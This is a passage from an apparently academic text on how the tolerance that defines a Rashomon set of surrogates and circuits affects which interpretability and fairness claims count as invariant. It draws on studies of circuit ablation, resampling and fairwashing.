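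If a paper reports the cut-off as a loss, a reader can convert between tolerances that use different reference points, or between ones that are added and ones that are multiplied. "Uses income" stops being an invariant once the cut-off reaches 5.5%, whether the researcher got there by adding 1.5 points to the best tree's 4%, adding half a point to the bank's 5%, or multiplying 4% by 1.375. These choices change the tolerance's value but not the order in which properties stop being invariants. Changing the measure or the inputs can change that order too, and then a reader can't convert between tolerances without going back to the surrogates.

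### Why closeness to each other is not enough

A fixed reference point, such as the loss of the best tree, settles which surrogates are in the set. Suppose three trees disagree with the network on 4.0%, 4.8% and 5.6% of inputs, and ε is one percentage point. With a cut-off one point above the best tree, at 5.0%, the trees at 4.0% and 4.8% are in the set and the one at 5.6% is out. If we instead called two surrogates equally faithful whenever their losses differed by at most ε, the tree at 4.8% would be as faithful as each of the other two, but those two would not be as faithful as each other. That relation isn't transitive, so it doesn't sort surrogates into separate classes.

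Small changes can also add up when the reference isn't fixed. Chen and colleagues describe ACDC, a method that removes edges from a network one at a time and keeps any edge whose removal has an effect above a threshold. If the method compares each new circuit with the previous one, the threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and a thousand removals that each raise the KL divergence by 0.0005 would raise it by 0.5 in total.

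The same problem arises when a researcher makes a surrogate of a surrogate. Sun and Toneva (2026) study interpretations of circuits in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. An interpretation is a causal model that summarises a circuit. Its variables stand for groups of the circuit's variables and respond to interventions in the matching way. It is η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's by at most η across the inputs of the task, so η is an absolute limit. They prove that an η-faithful interpretation of an η-faithful interpretation is 2η-faithful to the original circuit. The proof guarantees no tighter bound because the two errors may point in the same direction.

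That proof relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. KL divergence doesn't satisfy it. Suppose a network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.5, a circuit gives it 0.1, and a simplified version of the circuit gives it 0.01. The divergence is 0.51 from the network to the circuit and 0.14 from the circuit to the simplified version, but 1.61 from the network to the simplified version, more than twice the sum of the other two. A researcher who uses KL divergence should therefore compare every surrogate directly with the network.

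### When the best surrogate is a poor one

A fixed reference point doesn't help much if the reference is bad. If the best tree of depth three disagrees with the network on 30% of inputs, a tolerance of one percentage point gives a set of trees that all disagree with it on between 30% and 31%. These trees may share many properties, but none of them imitates the network well.

The linear surrogates of the loan network had this problem. All four claims about their weights were invariants at ε = 0.005, but even the best surrogate left 38.4% of the variance in the network's scores unexplained. These surrogates don't rule out that the network does something quite different from adding up income and savings.

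The shared properties can be even more misleading in a more extreme case. Suppose a network has a single input x, which follows a standard normal distribution, and outputs x². Because x² is symmetric around zero, the best straight line is flat, and its loss is 2, the entire variance of the output. A line with slope w has a loss of at least 2 + w², so at ε = 0.01 the Rashomon set contains only lines with slopes between −0.1 and 0.1. Every surrogate in the set therefore gives x almost no influence, even though x completely determines the output.

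You can easily check for this gap by looking at the best loss. *Faithful to What?* does so for linear surrogates with a linearity score, the share of variance in the network's output that a linear surrogate explains. In the x² example the score is zero. It is sensible to draw conclusions from surrogates within ε of the best only if the best surrogate's loss is also within an absolute limit. Fisher's team had to assume that some good model in their class relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, and an assumption like that is harder to defend when even the best model imitates the target badly.

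If no surrogate meets the ceiling, the researcher can try a larger class. Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits with between 30 and 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful. Enlarging the class lets a surrogate meet the ceiling, but the circuits are harder to read. The researcher then also has to recompute the critical tolerances, since the best surrogate has changed.

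If a surrogate can be any size, the gap can disappear without anyone learning anything. Sun and Toneva point out that a circuit is always an η-faithful interpretation of itself, with zero error, but that this trivial interpretation isn't very useful. Likewise, the full network is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself. A loss of zero is reassuring only if the surrogate is simple enough for someone to understand.

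### How ablation changes a circuit's score

For circuits, the loss also depends on how researchers ablate, or switch off, the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which values to put in their place, and whether to ablate at every token position in the prompt. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

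Miller's team then retested a circuit for indirect object identification that other researchers had found by hand in GPT-2. The original team had replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with average values at specific token positions, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller's team ablated connections instead of components, the score rose substantially, and in one version the median was well over 100%. The score tended to fall when they took the replacement values from another prompt instead of an average, and it also fell when they ablated every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Under a rule that requires at least 85%, the same circuit can pass or fail depending on the ablation method.

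A change of method can move some circuits' scores more than others, which changes their excess losses. Miller and colleagues show that it can also change which connections a circuit needs. They used a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". Its weights were compiled from a known program instead of trained, so researchers can see exactly how it works. The model uses one of its connections only to tell the position of each token, and this position information is the same for every input. If researchers replace the connection's value with its value from another input, the information survives, and a circuit can leave the connection out. If they replace the value with zeros, the information is lost, and the circuit has to include the connection.

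The critical tolerance of "includes this connection" is therefore zero with one kind of ablation and above zero with the other. Neither answer is a mistake. Miller's team wrote that the researcher has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. Three circuit-finding algorithms had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit on this model, but all three recovered it perfectly once the team used the same kind of ablation to define it and to search for it.

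The score also depends on how researchers average over prompts. The original team averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed a percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 3.00 and 0.01 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2.70 and 0.31. The circuit is 0.30 too low on the first prompt and 0.30 too high on the second, so averaging first cancels the errors and gives a score of exactly 100%. Computing percentages first gives 90% and 3,100%, which average to 1,595%.

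Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on single prompts, and they recommend that researchers evaluate the worst case as well as the average. Wu and colleagues reply that the extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. In GPT-2 small, the prompts on which the full model's output shifted least tended to have the largest relative errors but the smallest absolute ones. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had a relative error of 0.27, and the error rose to around 80 when they allowed more edges. A worst-case tolerance on the relative error would exclude circuits because of prompts on which the full model's output barely shifts. A worst-case limit on the absolute error, in logits or probability, makes more sense.

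### One task, 15,840 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much choices like these change what a researcher would report. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same tool would file compatible accounts. He studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, combining different settings for the discovery method, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, a threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every setting came from a published implementation. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations.

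Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard claim about which layers of the network were mainly responsible and how widely the circuit was spread. Two analyses chosen at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, from 41.1% of analyses, was that the behaviour came from a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it came from a sparse circuit in the late layers.

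Fixing the metric lowered the rate of disagreement by 13.8 percentage points, to 59.4%, which was more than fixing any other setting did. Fixing the threshold lowered it by only 2.5 points, and fixing the random seed by less than 0.1. The metric also strongly affected which analyses produced a circuit at all. Mahale chose each circuit's size using a rule based on the metric, and discarded the analysis if no circuit satisfied the rule. He discarded 0.3% of the analyses that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops without the circuit. He discarded 63.0% of those that used KL divergence, 67.9% for logit difference, and 77.9% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs by itself. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the usable circuits instead of the planned 25%.

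Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the claim, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. With size held fixed, the real circuits disagreed on the full claim 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges. So the methods do better than chance, but more than a quarter of same-sized pairs still identify different parts of the network.

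Some of the circuits were also poor imitations. A third of the usable ones had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits answered only about half the prompts correctly. A strict ceiling on the loss would probably exclude many of them. The circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges all led to the same claim, but so did random sets of that size, because sets that large include nearly every component. Their agreement therefore isn't evidence about GPT-2.

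Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can implement the same computation, so Mahale's circuits might too. He checked whether they succeeded on the same prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. (They scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.) The two studies are compatible because Makou's team varied the frequency of the prompts' tokens, while Mahale varied the method of analysis. Together, they suggest that circuits are more likely to agree when the same procedure produced them.

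Mahale's figures don't measure disagreement within a Rashomon set, because his analyses use different metrics and ablations. No single loss ranks all the circuits, so no value of ε corresponds to the 73.2%. His threshold helps decide how large a circuit to keep, not how much worse than the best it may be, so the small effect of fixing the threshold isn't evidence that ε hardly matters. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not done so when he published in August 2026.

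## When the tolerance is too small

Suppose a researcher sets the tolerance at a hundredth of a percentage point, and only the best tree meets it. That tree splits first on income and never uses postcode, so both facts count as invariants. She then queries the network on a new batch of loan applicants. This time a tree that splits first on savings matches the network slightly better, so her list of invariants changes even though the network is the same.

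The general argument against very small tolerances has four premises:

1. One surrogate is strictly better than all the others on the inputs that the researcher used.
2. The tolerance is smaller than that surrogate's lead, so the Rashomon set contains nothing else.
3. Every property of the only surrogate in the set counts as an invariant.
4. Another sample of inputs, another random seed or another search method could easily have put a different surrogate first.

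If all four premises are true, many of the "invariants" are facts about the sample, the seed or the search rather than the network. The premise that all of a lone surrogate's properties count as invariants follows from the definition, but the other three can be false.

When two surrogates are almost equally faithful, the less faithful one can easily appear better in a sample. Suppose tree A disagrees with the network on 4.0% of all applicants and tree B on 4.2%. These figures include the 1% of applicants on which both trees disagree with the network. In a random sample of 1,000 applicants, tree B will appear more faithful about 38% of the time, and the two will tie about 5% of the time. If only tree A uses income, a researcher with a tiny tolerance has about a 38% chance of reporting that no good tree uses income.

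In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits depend on the prompts used to find them. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, drawing prompts at random from the original dataset and allowing repeats. They then compared pairs of the resulting circuits by dividing the number of edges the two shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. But the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on an average of 44% of prompts. The result therefore shows that the circuit the search selects changes with the sample, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are all good.

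Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On a task where the model must complete a date range with a later year, one setting produced a circuit with 28 edges and an error of 19%, and another produced a circuit with 10 edges and an error of 20%. The circuits shared only three edges. If these were the only two circuits in the class, a tolerance of half a percentage point would include only the better one, so all 28 of its edges would be invariants. A tolerance of two points would include both circuits and leave three invariants.

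A fairly small set may be enough to avoid the quirks of a single surrogate. Arslan and colleagues fitted trees to data and ranked variables by importance using the best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. The single tree's ranking had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with that of the best 10,000 (1 means identical rankings) on only five datasets, while the ranking from the best 100 reached that level on 17.

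### What remains when data are plentiful

With 100,000 applicants instead of 1,000, tree B would look better than tree A only about 0.5% of the time. A researcher modeling real loan repayments may never get that many records, but one imitating a network can query it as often as she likes. This undermines the premise that another sample could easily have changed the winner. An exhaustive search also removes any dependence on the seed, but is feasible only for small classes of surrogate.

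When the tolerance is too small, the properties that all surrogates share are quirks of the best approximation the class allows. Suppose a network adds two unrelated inputs, both normally distributed around zero, and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. The first input varies 5% more than the second. If the surrogates are trees with a single split, the best tree splits on the first input and disagrees with the network on 24.2% of cases. The best tree that splits on the second input disagrees on 25.8%. At any tolerance below 1.6 percentage points, "uses only the first input" is therefore an invariant, even though the network treats both inputs the same way. More queries won't change that, because the invariant comes from allowing only one split and from the small difference in how much the inputs vary.

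The best approximation also depends on which inputs the researcher cares about, and more samples from the same source don't settle that. Wu and colleagues found both kinds of variation in circuits. They traced some of the variation between batches of prompts to how the leading method scores edges. The method moves the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in steps and averages how sensitive the output is to an edge at each step, giving every step equal weight even if the edge's value hardly changes. Wu's team instead weighted each step by how much the value changed. The circuits they found in different batches overlapped at least as much as before and were about as faithful.

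The differences between sentence templates remained because the model uses different circuits for different templates. The team also tried models trained to have sparse connections, but found no strong evidence that this solved the problem. A better method can make the choice of circuit depend less on the batch, but someone still has to choose the mix of templates.

A larger tolerance gives some protection against a change in the mix of inputs. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this for losses between 0 and 1 in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. If the KL divergence between two distributions of inputs is at most ε²/8, a model whose loss is within ε/2 of the best on one distribution is within ε of the best on the other. They assume that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, which is true for surrogates because the target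 network is a fixed function.

Because ε is squared, the protection shrinks quickly as ε decreases. Suppose 5% of applicants are over 60 and only the age mix changes. The theorem covers an increase to about 6.2% at ε = 0.1, but only to about 5.1% at ε = 0.01. The set may survive larger changes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Resampling a small dataset

Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, show how unstable the Rashomon set can be when data are scarce. They used 124 observations from a standard test problem in which a known rule determines the outcome from three of six variables, with 5% of the labels wrong. They drew 500 bootstrap samples and computed the Rashomon set of small decision trees for each. The smallest set had ten trees and the largest had more than 10,000.

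They also measured how much the trees rely on the variable X₂, where zero means X₂ isn't important. In one resample, the good trees' reliance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good trees didn't rely on X₂. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which makes "relies on X₂" an invariant. X₂ is part of the rule, but a researcher with only the data from the first resample couldn't have concluded that.

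Whether a tolerance is too small depends on how much the losses vary from one sample to the next. The tolerance in this experiment was 0.05, which allows only six extra mistakes on 124 observations, whereas a bootstrap resample leaves out about 45 observations on average.

Hsu and colleagues prove a limit on that movement when the loss is the fraction of wrong labels. If K of the n observations change, raising the tolerance by 2K/n keeps every model from the old set in the new one. The factor of two arises because each changed observation can raise a model's loss by at most 1/n and lower the best loss by at most 1/n.

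By the same reasoning, changing K observations moves a property's critical tolerance by at most 2K/n. With 1,000 inputs and ε = 1 percentage point, a property with a critical tolerance of five points remains an invariant after any 19 inputs change. A property with a critical tolerance of 0.1 points can stop being an invariant when one input changes. In the experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, 45 of 124 observations were replaced, so the critical tolerance could move by up to 73 points and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

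### Combining the sets across resamples

Donnelly's team propose combining the Rashomon sets from all the resamples. For each resample b, they compute the share of trees in its set R_b for which a variable's importance is at most k. They then average that share over the resamples:

RID(k) = average over b of (trees in R_b with importance at most k) / (all trees in R_b)

Doing this for every k gives the Rashomon Importance Distribution, or RID. A resample with ten good trees gets the same total weight as one with 10,000, and a tree gets more weight if it is good in many resamples.

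They prove that with at least ln(2/δ)/(2t²) resamples, the estimate of RID at any given k is within t of the value from infinitely many resamples, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, that means 738 resamples. The proof needs only the fact that each share lies between 0 and 1, so it would work for surrogates too. However, it guarantees only that enough resamples went into the average, not that the original dataset was representative.

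To connect RID with the true process behind the data, the RID paper needs the further assumption that models close to the process in loss are also close to it in variable importance. It proves this for linear and additive models when the true process has the same form. The assumption is much harder to accept for surrogates, since a surrogate can match a network's outputs perfectly and still omit a feature that the network uses.

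In simulations, RID was less sensitive to the tolerance than a method that uses a single Rashomon set. The simulations varied the tolerance, ε, from 75% to 125% of its original value and measured how often each method's interval contained the true importance of a variable in new data. On one test problem, this rate stayed between 87.2% and 88.8% for RID but ranged from 60.5% to 75.6% for the other method.

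In return, RID gives up the requirement that all good models agree. In a search for genes that predict high levels of HIV in infected cells, its top result was LINC00486, which nobody had previously linked to HIV. RID gave this gene a 78.4% probability of having an importance above zero. In 96.2% of the resamples, however, the range of importance across the good trees included zero, so the consensus rule would have counted reliance on the gene as an invariant in only 3.8% of them.

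Donnelly's team treat this as a failure of the older method, which reports only the range. Their criticism is reasonable if the aim is to choose genes for expensive experiments, because a gene that most good trees rely on is a sensible place to start. But if the question is whether a good tree has to rely on LINC00486, the range gives the right answer, because in nearly every resample at least one good tree didn't. The 78.4% also depends on how many trees of each kind the class contains. If a tree that uses the gene has 50 slight variants and a tree that doesn't has only one, the average counts the first kind 50 times.

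Resampling has another drawback. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) points out that each resampled model is worse because it is fitted without some of the data, whereas the models in an ordinary Rashomon set are all fitted to the whole dataset. A researcher studying a network can avoid this by drawing fresh inputs and querying the network again, unless realistic inputs are scarce.

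### Exact ties

Even a tolerance of zero can leave more than one surrogate if several tie for best, as do the 85 perfect circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in the small XOR network. They also searched for interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way that is consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

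They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm for XOR and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match between steps and neurons, they ran the algorithm on one input but replaced an intermediate result with its value from another input. They made the corresponding replacement in the neurons and checked whether the outputs agreed. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

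As the two hidden layers widened from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. If anything, the circuit counts are too low, because the team skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

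Training the networks on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The totals make some of these disagreements look more serious than they are. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. In some of them, a neuron in the second layer computes OR, and in others it copies its first input. These differ only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, a combination that the first layer never produces under those interpretations. Other disagreements are real. One neuron in the first layer computes NAND (the opposite of AND) in half of the interpretations and NOR (the opposite of OR) in the rest, depending on how high an activation has to be to count as a 1.

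A finer measure of faithfulness would distinguish many of the tied circuits, but not different interpretations of the same circuit, because those interpretations all predict the same answers. Tightening the tolerance can't settle a disagreement between tied surrogates. In the XOR network, intervening on the neurons didn't settle the disagreement either, because both algorithms passed the test.

### When the search finds only part of the set

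Retraining a surrogate many times and keeping the sufficiently faithful ones usually finds only part of the Rashomon set. Like too small a tolerance, this can make too many properties look invariant. But while a small tolerance excludes the least faithful surrogates first, a partial search can miss some of the most faithful ones, and raising the tolerance won't recover them.

Suppose 1% of the good trees don't use income. If a researcher could draw 100 good trees at random, there would be a 37% chance that all of them used income. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 draws. Retraining can be worse than random drawing because the training method may favour certain kinds of surrogate. If it never produces a tree that doesn't use income, running it with more seeds won't find one.

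The number of models within the tolerance also depends on the source of randomness. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares pools of models that differ in their starting weights, in the order of their training data, or in dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Different starting weights often gave the widest spread of accuracy, so fewer models fell within a given tolerance of the best. Changing the data order or dropout left more models within it. On simple datasets, even a small tolerance admitted every model in the pool. Raising the tolerance further then removes no more invariants, but only because the pool has no more models to add.

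A circuit extracted in a single run can be misleading. When Makou and colleagues repeated an extraction from Pythia models with new prompts from the same frequency band, the average overlap between the circuits was 0.80 in the smallest model and only 0.39 in the largest. They also pooled the repeated runs and looked for edges that appeared in all five frequency conditions. Depending on the model, only 57–82% of those edges appeared in all three repeats, so counting only edges found in every repeat would have left fewer.

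Even the edges common to all five conditions didn't make a good circuit by themselves. They recovered 71.4% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but just 13.7% in the largest. The rest of the accuracy depended on edges shared by most but not all conditions.

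## When the tolerance is too large

Suppose a network approves 90% of loan applicants. A tree that approves everyone uses no inputs, yet it disagrees with the network on only 10% of applicants. If the best tree disagrees on 4%, a tolerance of six percentage points admits the tree that approves everyone. At that tolerance or any larger one, no input appears in every good tree.

Every claim of that kind therefore has a critical tolerance of at most six points, however heavily the network relies on the input. If a network approves 97% of applicants and the best tree disagrees with it on 2%, the limit is one point. A researcher can find this limit quickly by scoring the best surrogate that ignores its inputs. Any ε at or above the limit is too large to support claims about which inputs matter.

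Interesting claims usually drop out of the consensus well before that. Laberge and colleagues fitted flexible models to COMPAS risk scores, which run from 1 to 10, and compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, who scored 6, with a 54-year-old white man with three priors, who scored 3. In the best-fitting model, age and race both helped to explain why the younger man scored higher. At a tolerance of 2% of the lowest loss, the set also included models in which the younger man's race lowered his score, so the models no longer agreed on the direction of race's effect. His age still raised his score in every model and mattered more than any other input. A larger tolerance would eventually remove that claim too.

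These models imitated COMPAS fairly poorly, with a typical error of about 2.1 points, and they used seven inputs, while COMPAS uses 137. Laberge's team warn against reading the result as a fact about COMPAS.

### Why most of a large set lies near the cut-off

The number of models in the set can grow extremely fast with ε. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies the largest possible Rashomon set for models of data, with no restriction on the kind of model. With two labels, N records can be labeled in 2^N ways, and each labeling counts as a model. The reference is an ideal model that knows each record's true probability p of a positive outcome and always predicts the likelier label. Changing its prediction for one record lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|/N, which is 0 if p is 0.5 and 1/N if the outcome is certain. The Rashomon set contains every labeling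 whose changes from the reference lower expected accuracy by at most ε in total.

For large N, this set has roughly B(ε)^N members, where B rises from 1 when ε is zero to 2 when every possible labelling is in the set. On a German credit dataset with 1,000 records, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.02 raises B from 1.16 to 1.32 and the number of models in the set from 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹. Fewer than one in 10⁵⁴ of the models in the larger set also meet the 0.005 tolerance. Dai's team prove that, for small ε, the average member comes close to the limit set by ε as N grows.

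Their proof doesn't cover surrogates scored by label disagreement, because it applies only when the amount a change adds to the score varies continuously from record to record. Every disagreement with a network adds the same 1/N. But counting gives the same result. There are about 2.7 × 10²³ ways to disagree with a network on at most ten of 1,000 inputs, and 99% of them disagree on exactly ten. If the limit is 20 inputs, the number rises to 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

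Readable surrogates are a far smaller class, since a tree of depth three can't produce most of these labellings. When Dai and colleagues looked only at logistic regressions, the ones within the tolerance used on average about 40%, 15% and 2% of that tolerance on three datasets. However, they fitted these models to data, which favours low error, so the class may contain many worse models that fitting would never produce.

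For linear surrogates under squared loss, the Rashomon set is a solid ellipsoid. The volume of the region where excess loss is below t is proportional to t^(k/2), where k is the number of weights. The excess loss of a surrogate picked at random from the ellipsoid therefore averages k/(k + 2) of the tolerance, which is half with two weights and 91% with 20.

Having many surrogates near the cut-off doesn't by itself remove an invariant, because the consensus rule doesn't count surrogates. But when a higher ε does remove one, the only surrogates that lack the property are those the old cut-off excluded, and they are the least faithful in the new set.

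### What faithful surrogates must have in common

Faithfulness guarantees some shared properties for any class of surrogate. Suppose every surrogate in the set disagrees with the network on at most a share d of inputs, where d is the best surrogate's disagreement plus ε. Two surrogates can give different labels only where at least one of them disagrees with the network, which happens on at most 2d of inputs, so they agree on at least 1 − 2d. If the best tree disagrees with the network on 4% of inputs and ε is one percentage point, d is 5%, and any two trees in the set agree on at least 90% of inputs.

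With only two possible labels, two surrogates agree with each other wherever both disagree with the network. The trees described earlier disagree with the network on 4.0% and 4.2% of applicants, including 1% on which both disagree with it. Removing that 1% from each figure leaves 3.0% and 3.2%, so the trees differ from each other on 6.2% of applicants.

The guarantee weakens as the number of surrogates grows. For m surrogates, the share of inputs on which all of them agree is at least 1 − md, which is zero for 20 surrogates with d = 5%. Each of the 20 could be wrong about a different twentieth of the applicants. Any two would still agree on 90% of applicants, but all 20 would never agree on the same applicant.

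Group averages vary less between surrogates. Take the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and let a be the smaller group's share of the population. If a surrogate disagrees with the network on a share d of the population, its gap differs from the network's by at most d/a. As in the earlier example with equal groups, the extreme case has all the disagreements in one group. Here that is the smaller group, where they make up a share d/a of the members.

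Suppose the network's approval rate is 17 points higher for men than for women, and a third of applicants are women. A surrogate with no gap must disagree with the network on at least 0.17 × 1/3, or about 5.7%, of applicants. If d is 5%, every surrogate's approval rate is still at least two points higher for men, and if d is 2%, it is at least 11 points higher. "Favours men" is therefore an invariant whenever d is below 5.7%, so the researcher doesn't need to search for counterexamples. If the best tree disagrees on 4% of applicants, the critical tolerance of this property is at least 1.7 points.

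The same gap is easier to remove in a model of data. Dai and colleagues found that eliminating the gap between men and women reduced accuracy by slightly more than two points on census data and by 0.4 points on the German credit data. The fairest model on the credit data changed the predictions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, but accuracy barely fell because these could be people whose outcomes were close to a coin toss. When a surrogate's loss counts label disagreements, changing the labels of such people adds as much to the loss as changing any others. Under KL divergence, these changes can be almost free of loss, since swapping probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 barely increases it.

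### How far surrogates hide a gap in practice

In a 2021 study of fairwashing, Aïvodji and colleagues found logistic regressions with less than half the unfairness of the models they imitated. Their results show how much of this freedom real surrogates can use. The table compares the deep networks' gaps with the lowest fidelity these surrogates could have had. The last column shows how far the disagreement at that fidelity could move the gap if the two groups were the same size. With unequal groups, it could move further.

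| Dataset | Network's gap | Surrogates' fidelity | Possible change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 16 points | above 92% | 16 points |
| Bank marketing | 9 points | above 96% | 8 points |
| COMPAS | 28 points | above 81% | 38 points |
| Credit card default | 3 points | above 90% | 20 points |

The fidelity figures cover several kinds of target model and four measures of unfairness, so a particular surrogate may have done better. All the figures are consistent with the bound. If a third of the people in the census data are women, halving the network's gap requires at least 2.7% disagreement, and the surrogates' fidelity allowed up to 8%.

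Whether a tolerance is too large depends on the claim it has to support. On the credit card data, the network's gap is so small that a surrogate can remove it by disagreeing with the network on 1.5% of people, assuming groups of equal size. At 90% fidelity, a surrogate's faithfulness therefore doesn't show which group the network favours. On COMPAS, the same fidelity would guarantee that the surrogate has a gap of at least eight points in the network's direction, again with groups of equal size.

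In an earlier experiment, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (*Fairwashing*, 2019) used short rule lists to imitate a random forest trained on census data. From many candidates, they chose the most faithful list whose gap was at most half the forest's. That list matched the forest on 90.8% of people and had a gap of 5.8 points, compared with the forest's 13. If a third of the people were women, narrowing the gap this much required disagreeing with the forest on only 2.4% of people, and removing it entirely would have required 4.3%. The list disagreed on 9.2%, so a more flexible class of surrogate could have hidden more of the gap while being more faithful.

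The rule list and the forest also differed in how much each input influenced their predictions. Gender ranked second for the forest and last for the rule list. On data about reoffending, race ranked fifth for the forest and thirteenth for the rule list, though the rule list's predictions there matched the forest's for only 74.8% of people.

In the 2021 study, the team also fixed a level of fidelity, between 70% and 98%, and looked for the lowest and highest gaps among logistic regressions that met it. A company can use a surrogate that faithful to hide the network's gap if the range is wide, but not if every surrogate at that level has a gap close to the network's. The range was wider on the census data than on COMPAS, which fits with their finding that fairwashing was easier there.

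A researcher can also protect the gap by limiting disagreement within each group. If disagreement is at most d in both groups, the gap can change by at most 2d, however small one group is. In the example with a 17-point gap, a limit of 5% in each group guarantees that every surrogate's gap is at least seven points, while an overall limit of 5% guarantees only two. If one group made up a tenth of the population, an overall limit of 5% would allow the gap to change by 50 points. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a related check for fairwashing, which compares a surrogate's fidelity across groups. They note that some difference is inevitable when the surrogate is imperfect.

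### Conflicting predictions from faithful surrogates

Surrogates can stop agreeing about individual people even while all of them remain faithful. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied surrogates of networks that make predictions from census data, medical images and text. They took one surrogate as a reference and produced thousands of variants by randomly switching off 1% to 10% of its units. They then measured the share of people for whom at least one variant contradicted the reference, and the largest share for whom any single variant did.

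On the three census tasks, between 20% and 100% of people received conflicting predictions. The table gives the results for the mildest variants, with at most 3% of units switched off.

| Prediction | People with conflicting predictions | Most conflicts from any single variant |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Employed | 28–65% | 4–5% |
| Moved house in the past year | 40–100% | close to 0% |

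These columns are compatible for the same reason that any two of 20 trees can agree on 90% of applicants without all 20 agreeing on anyone. Each variant contradicts the reference on a few people, but different variants do so on different people. The figure of 100% is still surprising, because one would expect variants of the same network to disagree mainly about the same borderline cases. If each of 5,000 variants contradicts the reference on 0.1% of people, there are five contradictions per person on average, and they would have to be spread evenly enough for everyone to get at least one.

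The results for text, where the task was to classify the sentiment of financial sentences, are easier to interpret. As Baltz and colleagues switched off more units, fidelity fell only from 93.1% to 92.3% with one way of building the surrogate, while the share of sentences with conflicting labels rose from 14% to 87%. On chest X-rays, fidelity stayed near 96% while the share with conflicting labels rose from about 30% to more than 70%. An increase in tolerance that looks negligible on average can therefore remove most of the predictions that the surrogates share.

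The true disagreement may be larger, because the team explored only the neighbourhood of one surrogate for each target and method. The surrogates had the same architecture as the target networks, so the conflicts can't be explained by surrogates being too simple to imitate their targets.

Numerical predictions can vary just as much. In their study of house prices, Laberge and colleagues allowed an extra error of $200, which is small for houses worth between $50,000 and $500,000. The good models' predictions for the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, ranged from $40,000 to $83,000.

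A surrogate tree that approves an applicant can't explain why the network rejected him, even if it matches the network on 95% of other applicants. A researcher can query the network to learn what it predicts for him, but to explain that prediction with a surrogate, she also needs to require that the surrogate match the network on him.

### Whether one surrogate should have a veto

A natural objection to the consensus rule is that a single poor surrogate can rule out a claim that holds for the other 999. A majority rule would instead accept any claim that holds for more than half of the surrogates, or for some higher share such as 90%.

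One cost of majority rule is that the accepted claims may contradict each other. Suppose three surrogates rank three inputs by importance:

- Surrogate 1: income, savings, age
- Surrogate 2: savings, age, income
- Surrogate 3: age, income, savings

Two of the three rank income above savings, two rank savings above age, and two rank age above income. Each claim has majority support, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking is consistent with all three.

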